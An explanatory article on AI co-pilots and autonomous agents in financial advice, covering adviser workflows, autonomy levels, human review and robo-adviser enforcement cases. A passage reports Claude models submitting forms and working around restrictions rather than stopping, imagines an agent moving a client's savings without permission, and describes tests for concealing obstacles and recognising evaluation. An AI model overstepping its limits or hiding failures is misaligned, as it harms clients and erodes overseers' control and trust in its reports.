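# AI as Co-Pilot in Financial Advice, and Whether Human Review Can Be Dropped as Accuracy Rises

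## What financial advisers do and where AI has entered their work

A financial adviser recommends investments or financial plans to clients for a fee, a commission or a percentage of the money under management. Clients typically ask how much to save for retirement, which funds to hold, and how to draw an income after they retire. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers.

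Advisers read and write many documents for each recommendation, including statements, meeting notes, forms and letters. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, firms have been giving parts of that work to AI. In the usual arrangement, often called co-pilot, the AI prepares a note, message or plan, and an adviser checks it before a client relies on it.

The AI that does this drafting is usually a large language model (LLM), which writes answers, drafts and plans on request. It is trained on text to predict the next fragment from everything that came before, and it writes its replies by repeating that prediction. It looks nothing up unless the firm has connected it to records or other tools. Banks and brokers used AI long before LLMs, but each older model did one narrow job, such as scoring a loan or flagging a suspicious payment. An LLM can attempt almost any task that can be described in words.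 Few financial firms train their own. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of the financial firms surveyed had internal workflows built on outside suppliers' models. LLMs can also give different answers to similar questions when the wording or context changes. Mills considers that acceptable in drafting but much harder to defend where a firm has to show why it treated one customer differently from another.

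### One advice case, from first meeting to yearly review

The most convenient list of how American firms use these models comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. Its 2025 oversight report mentioned three uses of generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images): summarising several sources into one document, analysing separate data sets together, and finding passages in a firm's own policies (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). The 2026 edition, which FINRA presented as an aid to firms' compliance planning, lists 14. FINRA meant the categories as a shared terminology, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). They describe techniques, so matching them to the steps of an advice case takes some interpretation.

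Suppose a 58-year-old hospital technician comes to an adviser. She has $400,000 in retirement accounts and six years left on her mortgage, and she wants to retire at 64. Half an hour into the meeting, she mentions that she has promised to give her daughter $60,000 towards a house in two years.

The adviser first records the client's income, spending, debts, dependants, tax, existing investments and plans. UK advisers call the result a fact-find. AI is already well established in this step. The National Law Review reports that summarization and information extraction is the most common of the 14 uses, and Mills cites summarising fact-finds as an example of AI serving an adviser as a simple tool. Two more of FINRA's categories fit here. Data transformation could mean turning a scanned statement into rows that planning software can read, and classification and categorization could mean sorting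 a year of bank transactions into types of spending. The client may never see this output, but every later step draws on it, so if the summary omits the $60,000, the plan will be wrong however carefully everyone does the rest.

Next the adviser judges how much risk the client should take. Advisers usually start with a questionnaire (what would you do if your portfolio fell by a fifth?) and follow it with a conversation, because being willing to bear a loss is different from being able to afford one. The technician might stay calm in a falling market but be unable to afford the loss in the two years before the money for the house is due. Sentiment analysis is the FINRA category closest to this step. An LLM can compare a client's questionnaire answers with the notes from the conversation and point out where they disagree.

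Planning consists largely of projecting contributions, returns, inflation, tax and spending year by year to see whether the money lasts. Ordinary software has done that arithmetic for decades. An LLM helps with the work around it, such as setting up a version of the plan in which the technician retires at 62, or answering a plain-English question about the results. FINRA calls these kinds of work "modeling and simulation" and "query."

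The adviser then makes a recommendation, which might be that the technician keep the $60,000 in cash and short-dated bonds, spread the rest across shares and bonds, and raise her contributions. FINRA has a category for this too, called personalization and recommendation. Mills describes an AI that compares products across the whole market and recommends one, while the adviser directs the work and signs it off. How much is left to the AI varies widely between systems. Two legal ideas apply to the recommendation, whether the adviser or the AI drafts it.

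Suitability is the requirement that a recommendation fit the client's goals, means, horizon (how long until she needs the money) and willingness to take risk. A fund that holds only shares may suit a 30-year-old saving for retirement but is plainly unsuitable for the technician's $60,000. The adviser needs a reasonable basis for the match, based on facts about the client. The test applies when the recommendation is made, so unsuitable advice remains unsuitable even if the shares later double. A draft can therefore be accurate in every statement about a fund and still be unsuitable because it misses one fact about the client.

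A fiduciary duty is the duty to put the client's interest first. Lawyers usually divide it into care, which means doing the work competently, and loyalty, which means not favouring oneself or one's firm at the client's expense. If two funds would both suit the technician, suitability alone would allow either, but a fiduciary may not pick one because it pays the firm more. In the United States, investment advisers owe this duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, while brokers must meet a separate "best interest" standard when they make recommendations to retail customers. In the UK, FCA rules require firms to act in the client's best interests, and the Consumer Duty requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

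Once the technician agrees, somebody has to open accounts, fill in transfer forms and place trades. FINRA's category for this work is workflow automation and process intelligence. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps with software tools, could do some of it. Mills says an agent might prepare an application, update a customer record or initiate a payment. Firms are much keener on the first two than on the third. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), fewer than 10% of responding UK firms expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting deployments still at the planning stage.

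The client mostly sees letters and emails. In the UK the central document is the suitability letter, which sets out what the adviser recommends and why it fits. Mills lists drafting these letters and summarising fact-finds as basic uses of AI. Content generation and drafting, translation, and conversational AI and question answering all belong to this step. Errors at this step also reach people outside the firm fastest. The National Law Review raises the case of a tool that answers client emails by itself, even though one of those emails may contain a complaint that the employee has no authority to answer alone.

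Record-keeping continues throughout the case. A firm must be able to show, years later, what it recommended and on what facts. AI adds to the file because the controls Goodwin lists from FINRA's report include logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version produced them. At the yearly review, the adviser goes back to that file, asks what has changed and adjusts the portfolio. AI analysis and pattern recognition can help spot a client whose spending has drifted from the plan. But if the first summary left out the daughter's house and nobody noticed, the review starts from the same incomplete record.

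The remaining two of the 14 are coding and synthetic data generation (making artificial records, for instance to test software). The firm's technologists handle both, and the work seldom involves a client's case directly.

Most of this work stays inside the firm. The law firm Covington (2025) reports that the uses FINRA observed were largely for making internal processes more efficient and retrieving information. The pattern is similar worldwide. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 79% of financial firms had at least piloted AI for process automation, and 75% each for data visualisation and software engineering. Customer support, at 74%, was the only customer-facing use in the top five. Internal drafts are a safer place to start because they go through an adviser before anything reaches the client. But errors can still reach the client, because the adviser writes the client's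 letter from the internal summary.

### How many firms use AI, and what the surveys count

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% said they use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to Lewis Silkin. The trend is less clear than these figures suggest because, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes, both the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024. Legal 500 also notes that most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

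That survey covers artificial intelligence and machine learning of any sort, including LLMs and agents, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). A bank with a single fraud-detection model would therefore count as a user. Still, generative AI now makes up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported. Use is also very uneven. Lewis Silkin reports that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the systems.

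Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people then made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Legal 500, so people still normally make the decisions in UK finance.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge survey covered 352 financial firms worldwide, 203 of them financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions. It counted 81% of them as adopting AI, a figure Mills also cites. That total includes the 41% that were only piloting AI, along with 26% that were scaling it up and 14% that described it as transforming the organisation, so about half of the adopters had not got past a pilot. For generative AI alone, 71% of firms had reached the pilot stage or beyond. Firms volunteered for the survey and rated their own adoption, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative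 Finance acknowledges that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond.

The 86% and 81% figures come from surveys of the wider financial industry, including banks, insurers and payment companies, and a firm can count as a user even if it doesn't use AI on clients' plans. The figures show that AI is common in the firms around advisers, but not what share of advisers use it or how many let an LLM draft a suitability letter.

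Clients are also using AI on their own. According to FCA figures reported by The Paypers (2026), 80% of people aged 18 to 40 who are fairly new to investing have used AI to help them with it, yet only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse after acting on a general-purpose tool's output. When a client pays an adviser, a regulated firm is accountable for the recommendation.

### What it means for an output to be wrong

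For advice, an AI output is wrong when it contains a material error, meaning one that could change what the adviser recommends or what the client does. A misspelt street name in a meeting note doesn't qualify. The best-known kind of error is the hallucination, a plausible but false statement, such as a reference to a tax allowance that doesn't exist. In the Cambridge survey, 70% of financial firms named hallucinations and unreliable outputs among their top risks. Omissions are harder to see, because a summary of the technician's meeting that leaves out the $60,000 may still contain only true sentences.

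Some errors can be checked against a record. A balance in the draft, for example, either matches the client's statement or doesn't. Recommendations are harder to judge, since one competent adviser might put half of the technician's long-term money in shares and another 60%, and both could defend the choice. A recommendation counts as wrong when it falls outside what a competent adviser could defend on that client's facts. The error rate is the share of outputs that contain a material error before anyone has reviewed them. A figure for it means little unless readers know which outputs were tested and who decided what was wrong. Mills also warns that a model can perform strongly in general and still be unreliable in the cases that matter most to consumers.

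If the error rate falls to 1%, an adviser who reads a hundred drafts will, on average, find 99 that need no correction, and the client pays for the time spent reading them. If advice cost less, more than 9% of people might take it. Review may also do less good than it appears to, since Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded or rely too readily on the model. But the one draft that does need correcting may be the one that puts the technician's $60,000 into shares.

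## How a co-pilot differs from AI that acts alone

Suppose an AI drafts the plan that puts the technician's $60,000 into shares. In a co-pilot arrangement, her money stays where it is until the adviser accepts the draft. An AI that acts alone could place the order a second after making the mistake. A firm could use the same model, with the same error rate, for both. The two arrangements differ in which systems the firm has connected the model to and whether the software has to wait for a person's approval.

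### From the client meeting to the sent email

The US bank Morgan Stanley gives its advisers two tools built on models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Assistant answers advisers' questions from the bank's documents, and Debrief takes notes in client meetings and drafts the follow-up. Morgan Stanley (2024) announced Debrief in June 2024, and the research firm Celent reports that 15,000 of the bank's advisers have access to it.

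Debrief works from a recording of a Zoom call, which requires the client's consent. It uses OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, and the LLM GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*. Whisper transcribes the call, and GPT-4 condenses the transcript into notes, a to-do list and a draft email to the client. GPT-4 works only from the transcript, so if Whisper transcribes the technician's "sixty thousand" as "sixteen thousand", the notes will repeat the mistake even though they read well.

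The adviser then receives an email with a link to the notes. According to Celent, the adviser reviews and edits both the notes and the draft message. Morgan Stanley says advisers send the message at their discretion. Debrief also saves a note in Salesforce, the database that holds the bank's client records.

A person clearly has to act before the email is sent, but it is less clear whether the same is true before the note is saved. OpenAI describes the notes as going into the client database automatically, but also says that advisers review and adjust outputs before finalising them. Neither company says what happens to a note that the adviser never opens. An error in the note could matter more than one in the email, because the client was at the meeting and may object to a wrong email, whereas nobody may look at the saved note until the yearly review.

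The Assistant instead answers advisers' questions using a library of 100,000 documents. An adviser might ask what the bank's research recommends for money that a client needs in two years. Software searches the library for relevant passages and gives them to the LLM with the question, and the LLM writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval. It gives the adviser a document to check the answer against, but the answer can still be wrong if the search finds an outdated document or the LLM misreads the right one.

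Morgan Stanley tested each tool before release on examples of the work it would do. Advisers and prompt engineers (specialists who write instructions for an LLM) graded the summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the bank built test sets for Debrief covering different types of meeting. It also runs a fixed set of sample questions every day to catch answers that have got worse. OpenAI reports that more than 98% of adviser teams use the Assistant, but publishes no error rate for either tool. High use shows that advisers find the Assistant helpful, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than an error rate would be. Both companies also had reason to present the project as a success.

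An adviser can check Debrief's notes much more easily than the Assistant's answers. She was at the meeting, so she can compare the notes with her memory. She asks the Assistant questions because she doesn't know the answers, so to check one she has to read the source document. Morgan Stanley's announcement ends with a warning that users should always verify AI output, which leaves that work to her.

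A firm can have advisers review automatic meeting notes and still keep most of the time they save. One adviser quoted by Morgan Stanley says Debrief saves about half an hour per meeting. The bank's wealth management division holds about a million Zoom calls a year, NBC Bay Area reported. If that half hour held for every call, Debrief would save 500,000 hours a year. Spending five minutes reading each set of notes would use about 83,000 of those hours, or a sixth, and less if the adviser's estimate already allowed for the reading.

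Newer tools go beyond notes and suggest what the client should do. Vanguard (2026) describes Expert Insights, which turns a client's portfolio data into "client-ready observations and recommendations" for an adviser to use. Vanguard was piloting it in April 2026 and planned a wider release later that year. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the broker Charles Schwab was launching an assistant for its own financial consultants that summarises past contacts, suggests actions, records the meeting and prepares the follow-up. Checking a suggested action takes more judgement than checking a note, because a recording of the meeting can't show whether the suggestion was right. Text that looks finished is also easier to send without reading it closely.

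Most advisers still use AI tools rather than agents, for jobs such as note-taking and preparing for meetings, according to Alison Dooher, who runs wealth services and platforms for Schwab's adviser business (RIA Channel's *Schwab's Alison Dooher On Unlocking Strategic Advantage Through AI*).

### Five roles for the person

Mills describes the path from such tools to independent AI by how the human's role changes. The human can be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. These roles come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This makes autonomy a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A firm can require an excellent model to ask before every step or let a poor one run unattended. Higher accuracy may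 be a good reason to give an agent more autonomy, but the firm still has to decide to do so.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends largely on the agent's tools. A program that runs calculations all night with nobody watching has high autonomy but very little agency, so it can't do much damage. An adviser's firm can therefore restrain an agent by making it ask for permission more often or by withholding access to the systems that move money.

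To see the roles in practice, suppose $150,000 of the technician's $400,000 is in a 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, with a former employer. She could leave it there, move it into her present employer's plan, or move it into an individual retirement account (IRA) that her adviser manages. The best choice depends on fees, the investments on offer and tax rules. An adviser who charges a percentage of the money under management has a conflict of interest, because moving the $150,000 into the IRA would increase the adviser's fee. A British client with an old workplace pension would face similar questions.

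At the **operator** level, the adviser runs the case and calls on the AI for small jobs, such as summarising the old plan's fee schedule. The AI may suggest actions, but it carries them out only after the adviser agrees. Feng and colleagues place products sold as "copilots" at this level.

**Collaborator.** The AI proposes a plan of work and the adviser rewrites it. They split the tasks, with the AI reading the documents for all three accounts while the adviser works out the tax and talks to the technician. The adviser can edit anything the AI produces or take over one of its tasks halfway through.

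When the adviser is a **consultant**, the AI leads. It works out the steps, compares the three destinations and asks the adviser questions, such as whether the technician might need the money before she retires. The adviser answers and asks for changes, but in Feng and colleagues' version may have no way to edit the work directly. Mills describes this role less consistently. In the summary of his review, the human decides after the AI recommends, but in the main text, the human gives guidance. That difference could determine whether the adviser or the AI chooses the IRA for the technician.

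When the user is an **approver**, the AI selects the IRA, fills in the forms and stops for a signature before submitting them, because somebody listed submission in advance as a step that needs approval. The AI takes unlisted steps without asking, and these could include choosing the fee assumptions that made the IRA look cheaper. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential, and that users who have lost interest may approve whatever they are shown.

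**Observer.** Months earlier, the adviser set a rule allowing the AI to consolidate any old account under $200,000 if that cuts the client's fees. The AI finds that the technician's 401(k) qualifies, moves it and records the transfer in a log, where the adviser sees it. Mills describes an AI that works within limits like these, while Feng and colleagues leave the user only an emergency off-switch. Switching the agent off would prevent further transfers but wouldn't reverse this one.

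The adviser goes from deciding to monitoring when their role changes from approver to observer. Suppose the adviser goes on holiday and answers no messages. If they are an operator, nothing happens. If they are a collaborator or consultant, the AI is left with unfinished work and unanswered questions. If they are an approver, a completed form waits for their approval. If they are an observer, the money moves anyway. But the adviser's influence shrinks well before they become an observer, because an approver can block the transfer but may never have seen how the AI compared the alternatives.

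Defined as AI whose work an adviser must accept before it takes effect, "co-pilot" covers more of this range than it does in Feng and colleagues' usage. The adviser can be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant who makes the final decision, or an approver, provided in the approver's case that every step with consequences for the client requires approval.

Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of a fully autonomous agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they say someone might still want one when a task is too complex for the user to follow, because the user's corrections may introduce mistakes that the agent would have avoided alone. For example, an adviser might overrule a correct tax calculation and give the client a wrong figure.

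One proposed way to measure how much help an agent needs is to run it alone on a set of tasks. If it misses a target accuracy, testers add simple approvals, then feedback, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least human involvement it needs to pass determines its level. An outside body would certify the result, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if the model, tools or setting changed. A firm could run this test on old advice cases, but it would first have to choose the target accuracy, and the result would depend heavily on that choice.

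### What "human in the loop" can mean

Firms often reassure clients that there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part somewhere in the process. Mills mentions three roles for that person: approving an action before it happens, supervising while the work runs, or reviewing by exception. A firm could truthfully use the phrase whether an adviser looks at the technician's transfer before it goes through or nobody looks at it unless the software flags it.

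Robinhood, a US broker known for its trading app, manages portfolios for 250,000 customers through its Strategies service, for which they pay $250 a year on average. *Should you trust AI to manage your money?* (Roberts, 2026) describes Strategies as an AI tool "guided by human advisors," a phrase that leaves open how much the humans do. Robinhood's product manager, Sam Nordstrom, contrasts it with older robo-advisers, which used a questionnaire to sort customers into one of about 20 baskets of funds. Strategies can consider more, such as a customer's plan to buy a home or substantial wealth held in stock options.

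It is less clear what a person approves. "Guided by human advisors" could mean that people choose the investments and write the rules for everyone, or that somebody looks at each customer's portfolio. Roberts reports no approval of individual cases. Human approval of every change looks implausible at this price, although an occasional check does not. A 15-minute check of every portfolio once a year would take 62,500 hours, or about 35 full-time employees, which the service could afford out of roughly $62.5 million in fees. Monthly checks would take more than 400 people, who would use up all of that money at $150,000 each in pay and overheads.

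Schwab's first generative AI feature for retail investors runs without an employee reviewing each output, but it gives the AI much less to do. In May 2026, Charles Schwab (2026) began showing clients AI-written summaries that explain what moved their portfolios, covering up to five holdings. Clients can refresh the summaries throughout the day, so an employee could not practically approve each one. Schwab presents them as information, not investment advice, and warns that they may contain hallucinated, stale or incomplete statements. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the feature has high autonomy and low agency. A false statement can reach the client unchecked, but no money moves unless the client acts on it.

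The fund company Fidelity takes a similar approach with Freya, which answers customers' questions about personal finance and makes clear that its answers are not advice, according to Roberts. Schwab is also planning an AI assistant for investors, with what it calls "clear handoffs to human agents and strict guardrails" (InvestmentNews' *Schwab touts AI as its biggest growth lever at investor day*). Employees see only the conversations handed to them, so they may never see a confident wrong answer that a client accepts.

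In these products, the client often becomes the person in the loop. Mills expects consumers to give agents continuing consent by setting boundaries in advance instead of agreeing to each step, and reports that one in five UK adults are already open to AI making decisions for them. But a client's approval doesn't check the same things as an adviser's. The technician can say whether she wants her old 401(k) moved, but she probably can't tell whether the AI compared the fees correctly, which is the sort of thing people pay an adviser to know.

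In a field experiment with a large European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* compared investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and it made customers more likely to follow it, especially when the investments were riskier. This is an advantage of the co-pilot when the advice is sound, but when the AI is wrong and the banker misses it, the same trust makes the client more likely to act on the mistake.

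### When the AI acts

Most discussion of AI accuracy concerns errors of content, such as hallucinations and omissions. An agent can also make errors of action, doing something it should not have done. Both kinds can harm a client, but they leave different amounts of time for someone to step in.

A wrong figure in a draft can go uncorrected for a day without hurting anyone. If an agent uses the same figure to sell a fund, the sale goes through at the market price before anyone has read the agent's reasoning, and the client may owe tax. Other actions are easy to undo, such as a change to a client's phone number, which takes a minute to correct. Mills therefore expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks first and to keep stronger controls on actions that are high in value or material to the customer's outcome.

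A small mistake in a 401(k) transfer can be expensive. The technician's old plan can send the $150,000 straight to her new account or pay it to her. If an agent ticks the wrong box and the plan pays her, the plan will generally have to withhold 20% for tax, which is $30,000. She then has 60 days to put $30,000 from other savings into the new account, or she will owe income tax on that amount. An adviser who reviewed the form first could correct the box before the transfer.

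Errors also build up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a ten-step transfer without a mistake about 90% of the time. A person who approves only the last step sees the finished form and may have no easy way to tell that an earlier step went wrong.

An agent can also have all its facts right and still exceed its instructions. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. In one incident, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submitting them. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction that blocks its task instead of stopping. The company said it was changing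 its training to make this less likely.

These incidents did not involve financial advice, and a list of incidents can't show how often an agent in an advice firm would behave this way. But a similar case is easy to imagine. An adviser tells an agent to prepare the technician's transfer and stop before sending it. The provider's website can't save an unfinished application, so the agent submits it. Every name, balance and account number is correct, so the form would get full marks on an accuracy test, even though the agent had moved a client's retirement savings without permission.

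Developers have to test for such behaviour separately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the failures the company looks for, including getting around explicit restrictions, taking destructive actions, exceeding permissions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI also tests whether a model conceals obstacles that stopped it from completing a task. Concealment is especially awkward for an observer, because an adviser who supervises by reading logs depends on the agent to record what went wrong.

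Good results on such tests leave some doubt, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI found that models with better scores on one of its tests also tended to behave better in actual use, so the scores help in choosing between models. They are a weaker guide to how often an agent will overstep with real clients. A co-pilot with no access to the transfer system can't make this kind of mistake, whatever its score.

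### Adjusting autonomy to the case

A firm can vary the AI's role from one decision to the next. *CoPilot-Finance*, a proposal from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, would do this with its own five levels, from passive display of information to full autonomy under set conditions. An algorithm would pick the level based on the complexity of the decision, the adviser's expertise and current market risk. The system would also adjust how much it explains to suit the user's proficiency. The scheme builds on the work of Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who classified the ways people supervise automated machines.

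The proposal estimates that this would improve decision quality by 28% and cut decision time by 35%, based on a simulation with 48 synthetic adviser profiles. No human advisers have taken part yet, and a trial with people awaits approval from an ethics board. Programmers set how attentive the simulated advisers are, but real advisers might read less carefully after the system had handled a run of easy cases for them, or lose track of which decisions were still theirs. The simulation can therefore only show that the algorithm works if advisers behave as assumed.

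Mills would decide where to place the human based on the value of an action and how easily someone could reverse it, but neither is among the three inputs to *CoPilot-Finance*. Moving the technician's 401(k) might look like a fairly simple decision, made with an experienced adviser in a calm market. The algorithm could then reasonably give the AI a good deal of freedom, even though $150,000 is more than a third of her savings and a mistake could be costly to correct.

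## Automated advice that already runs without a check on each client

Well before LLMs arrived, firms were managing clients' savings without approving each case. A robo-adviser assigns and manages portfolios by fixed rules, with little or no human contact. Wealthfront and Betterment, two of the best-known in America, manage money "on a discretionary basis", which means the client gives permission once and the software trades without asking again. Wealthfront was running part of its clients' tax planning this way by 2012, and Betterment reported $33.8 billion under management in 2022. Robo-advisers have more experience of working without prior review than any other part of the advice business, although their software is much simpler than an LLM.

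### From questionnaire to portfolio

Suppose the technician gives a robo-adviser $100,000 of her retirement savings. She fills in a form about her age, income, goal, when she will need the money, and how she would react to a loss. The software gives each answer points and adds them into a risk score. A table the firm wrote in advance matches each range of scores to a model portfolio, a ready-made mix of funds. A medium score might put her in 60% shares and 40% bonds.

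The software then keeps her at that mix, which is called rebalancing. If her shares rise by 30% and her bonds stay flat, shares make up $78,000 of her $118,000, or 66%. The software sells $7,200 of shares and buys bonds with the money, which brings shares back to 60%.

Many robo-advisers also offer tax-loss harvesting, which works only in taxable accounts and so would not help the technician's retirement savings. Suppose another client bought a fund for $20,000 and it is now worth $17,000. The software sells it, giving the client a $3,000 loss to set against taxable gains, and buys a similar fund to keep the client's investments nearly the same. Part of the benefit is only a delay in tax, because the new fund has a lower purchase price and will show a larger gain later. US tax law also disallows the loss for now if the client buys the same or a nearly identical fund within 30 days of the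 sale. A client can easily cause such a "wash sale" by accident in another account.

Nobody at the firm has looked at either client's case, but people made most of the decisions behind it. They wrote the questions, set the points, chose the funds and decided how far a portfolio may drift before the software trades. Engineers test changes to the code, and compliance staff are supposed to make sure that the firm's statements to clients still match what the code does.

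### Why firms could drop the check

An adviser who reviewed each of these cases would have very little to decide. In *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) studied a large American service in which an algorithm picks the portfolio and a human adviser explains it. An earlier draft, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. The algorithm used five glide paths, or schedules for the mix of shares and bonds, but when the researchers grouped 55,000 clients by how their holdings behaved, about 96% fell into two groups. A client's age and market movements together explained 71% of the variation in monthly returns, while the actual proportion of shares in the portfolio explained 75%, so anyone checking these portfolios one by one would mostly have been confirming the client's age.

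A firm can also test such a system thoroughly before launch. A form with eight questions and five answers to each has 390,625 combinations. A computer can run all of them and flag any that lead to an indefensible portfolio, such as one full of shares for somebody who needs the money next year. Because the same answers produce the same portfolio every time, a combination that passes does not need to be tested again until somebody changes the rules.

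An LLM that reads the transcript of a client meeting has no finite list of possible inputs, so a firm can test only a sample of what clients might say. Its answers can also change with the wording, and King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* warns against treating "AI advice" as one consistent product. The short menu is much easier to restore, because a firm can limit the LLM to a set of approved portfolios. That rules out exotic recommendations but not bad matches, since the LLM could still recommend an approved portfolio of shares for the technician's $60,000.

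A robo-adviser will miss the $60,000 every time if its form doesn't ask about large payments due soon, whereas an LLM might pick it up from a passing remark. A firm could have the LLM fill in the form from the conversation, ask the technician or her adviser to confirm the answers, and use fixed rules to choose the portfolio. They would then have to check only a dozen facts for each client instead of a whole plan.

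Exhaustive testing works for the step where a robo-adviser turns a client's answers into a portfolio, but not for tax-loss harvesting. Harvesting depends on prices, past trades, the client's other portfolios and whether one database passes the client's choices on to another, and nobody can list every combination of those.

### Three cases in which the check was missing

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates larger US investment advisers, brought its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers in December 2018, including one against Wealthfront (*In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC*, 2018). Cases followed against Schwab (SEC announcement, *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees*, 2022) and Betterment (*In the Matter of Betterment LLC*, 2023). Wealthfront and Betterment settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

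| Firm and fault | Period | Accounts affected | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront said it monitored all accounts to avoid wash sales, but did not | October 2012 to May 2016 | At least 31% of accounts enrolled in harvesting | $250,000 |
| Schwab misdescribed how it set the amount of cash in portfolios | March 2015 to November 2018 | Hundreds of thousands of users in all | $187 million |
| Betterment advertised daily scans for tax losses but scanned every other day | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $9 million for all the Betterment faults |
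| Betterment did not disclose limits on harvesting for clients who mixed its portfolios with another manager's | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | (as above) |
| Two coding errors at Betterment switched harvesting off | November 2015 to January 2019 | About 760 | (as above) |

Only the two coding errors were plain software faults. One stopped two of Betterment's client databases from working together, and the other affected accounts held in joint trusts. In both cases, clients had turned harvesting on but the software behaved as if they had not. These errors were the rarest fault but did the most damage per account. At least 700 accounts lost a total of about $1.1 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $1,570 each, while the reduced scanning cost 25,000 clients $1.9 million, or about $76 each.

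Somebody reading one of those 760 accounts might well have noticed that harvesting was on but nothing had been harvested for two years. Both errors came to light through questions from outside the firm, the first from a client in June 2018 and the second in January 2019 from an independent adviser whose clients used Betterment. Betterment's own staff would have found the errors harder to spot, because until October 2017 the firm kept no accurate record of which clients had turned harvesting on. A random sample of accounts could also have missed such a small group. If the firm had kept an accurate record, automatically comparing each client's choice with the setting in the trading software would have been cheaper than either kind of review.

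After finding the fault, Betterment fixed the trust accounts but wrongly concluded that those clients had lost nothing, so it neither told the others nor paid them. When it told clients about the database error, which had lasted nearly three years, it said only that they might have missed opportunities in 2018.

Betterment's other two faults were in what it told clients. In January 2016 it stopped scanning accounts every day because of limits on its trading volume. It didn't analyse what this would cost clients, and it kept sending emails saying that harvesting worked "every day". A reviewer looking at one client's account would have seen the losses that were harvested, but couldn't have seen those missed on days without a scan. The restriction on mixed portfolios was sensible, since it prevented wash sales between two managers who used the same funds. But Betterment hadn't told clients about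 it, so they couldn't consider its cost when choosing a second manager. In July 2017 the firm adopted a policy requiring compliance staff to check whether software changes made its disclosures out of date, but the wrong statements stayed up until 2019. The SEC blamed this partly on the lack of procedures requiring engineers and compliance staff to communicate.

Betterment (2023) replied that the problems involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested. That may be right, but an average shows little about how the problems affected a client whose harvesting was off for three years.

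Wealthfront's software also worked as programmed. Its programmers had not set it to check for every wash sale, and some occurred when it rebalanced a portfolio or a client ordered a trade. Wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the tax losses harvested from 2014 to 2016, but they affected at least 31% of enrolled accounts. A reviewer who picked ten enrolled accounts at random would have had a 98% chance of including at least one with a wash sale. To recognise it, the reviewer would have had to compare trades made weeks apart and know that the firm had promised to prevent wash sales. The $250,000 penalty, which also covered some advertising violations, went to the US Treasury.

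Reviewing individual accounts would have been least useful at Schwab, where the payment was largest. Schwab's robo-adviser put part of every portfolio in cash, which its affiliated bank could lend out at a profit. Schwab's own analyses showed that this would leave clients worse off under most market conditions, but the firm told them that a disciplined method determined the amount. Each portfolio held exactly as much cash as the model prescribed, so a reviewer checking for a match would have passed every one. The failure was one of loyalty rather than calculation, and the evidence was in the firm's internal analyses. Schwab says that "hundreds of thousands" of Americans have benefited from the service, which suggests how many clients one design decision can affect.

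Fixed rules repeat a mistake in every account they apply to, so reviewing the rules can do a lot of good. Once Betterment's engineers found a coding error, one repair fixed it for everybody. An LLM's mistakes may be more scattered. It could leave the technician's $60,000 out of one meeting summary and summarise the next client's meeting perfectly, and nobody reviewing the firm's model portfolios would find the omission.

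### Whether clients were better off

Clients can gain from a service that makes mistakes, especially if they would otherwise get no advice. The evidence for this is fairly encouraging, though it comes from quite different products.

An Indian brokerage gave its customers a tool that worked out how to spread their money across Indian shares, balancing expected return against risk, and made the trades easy to place (CFA Institute, 2019). *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) found that investors who had held fewer than five stocks became better diversified, had less volatile portfolios and earned better returns. Investors who were already diversified traded more, with no effect on average performance. In both groups, the tool reduced but did not eliminate some costly habits, including the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning shares and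 hold on to losing ones. People chose whether to adopt the tool, and those who did already traded more and had better risk-adjusted performance than those who did not, so the results may not carry over to the average saver.

Greig and colleagues show that advised clients at Vanguard earned higher average returns, with less variation between clients, than those who managed their own money, though the advised clients had chosen the service themselves.

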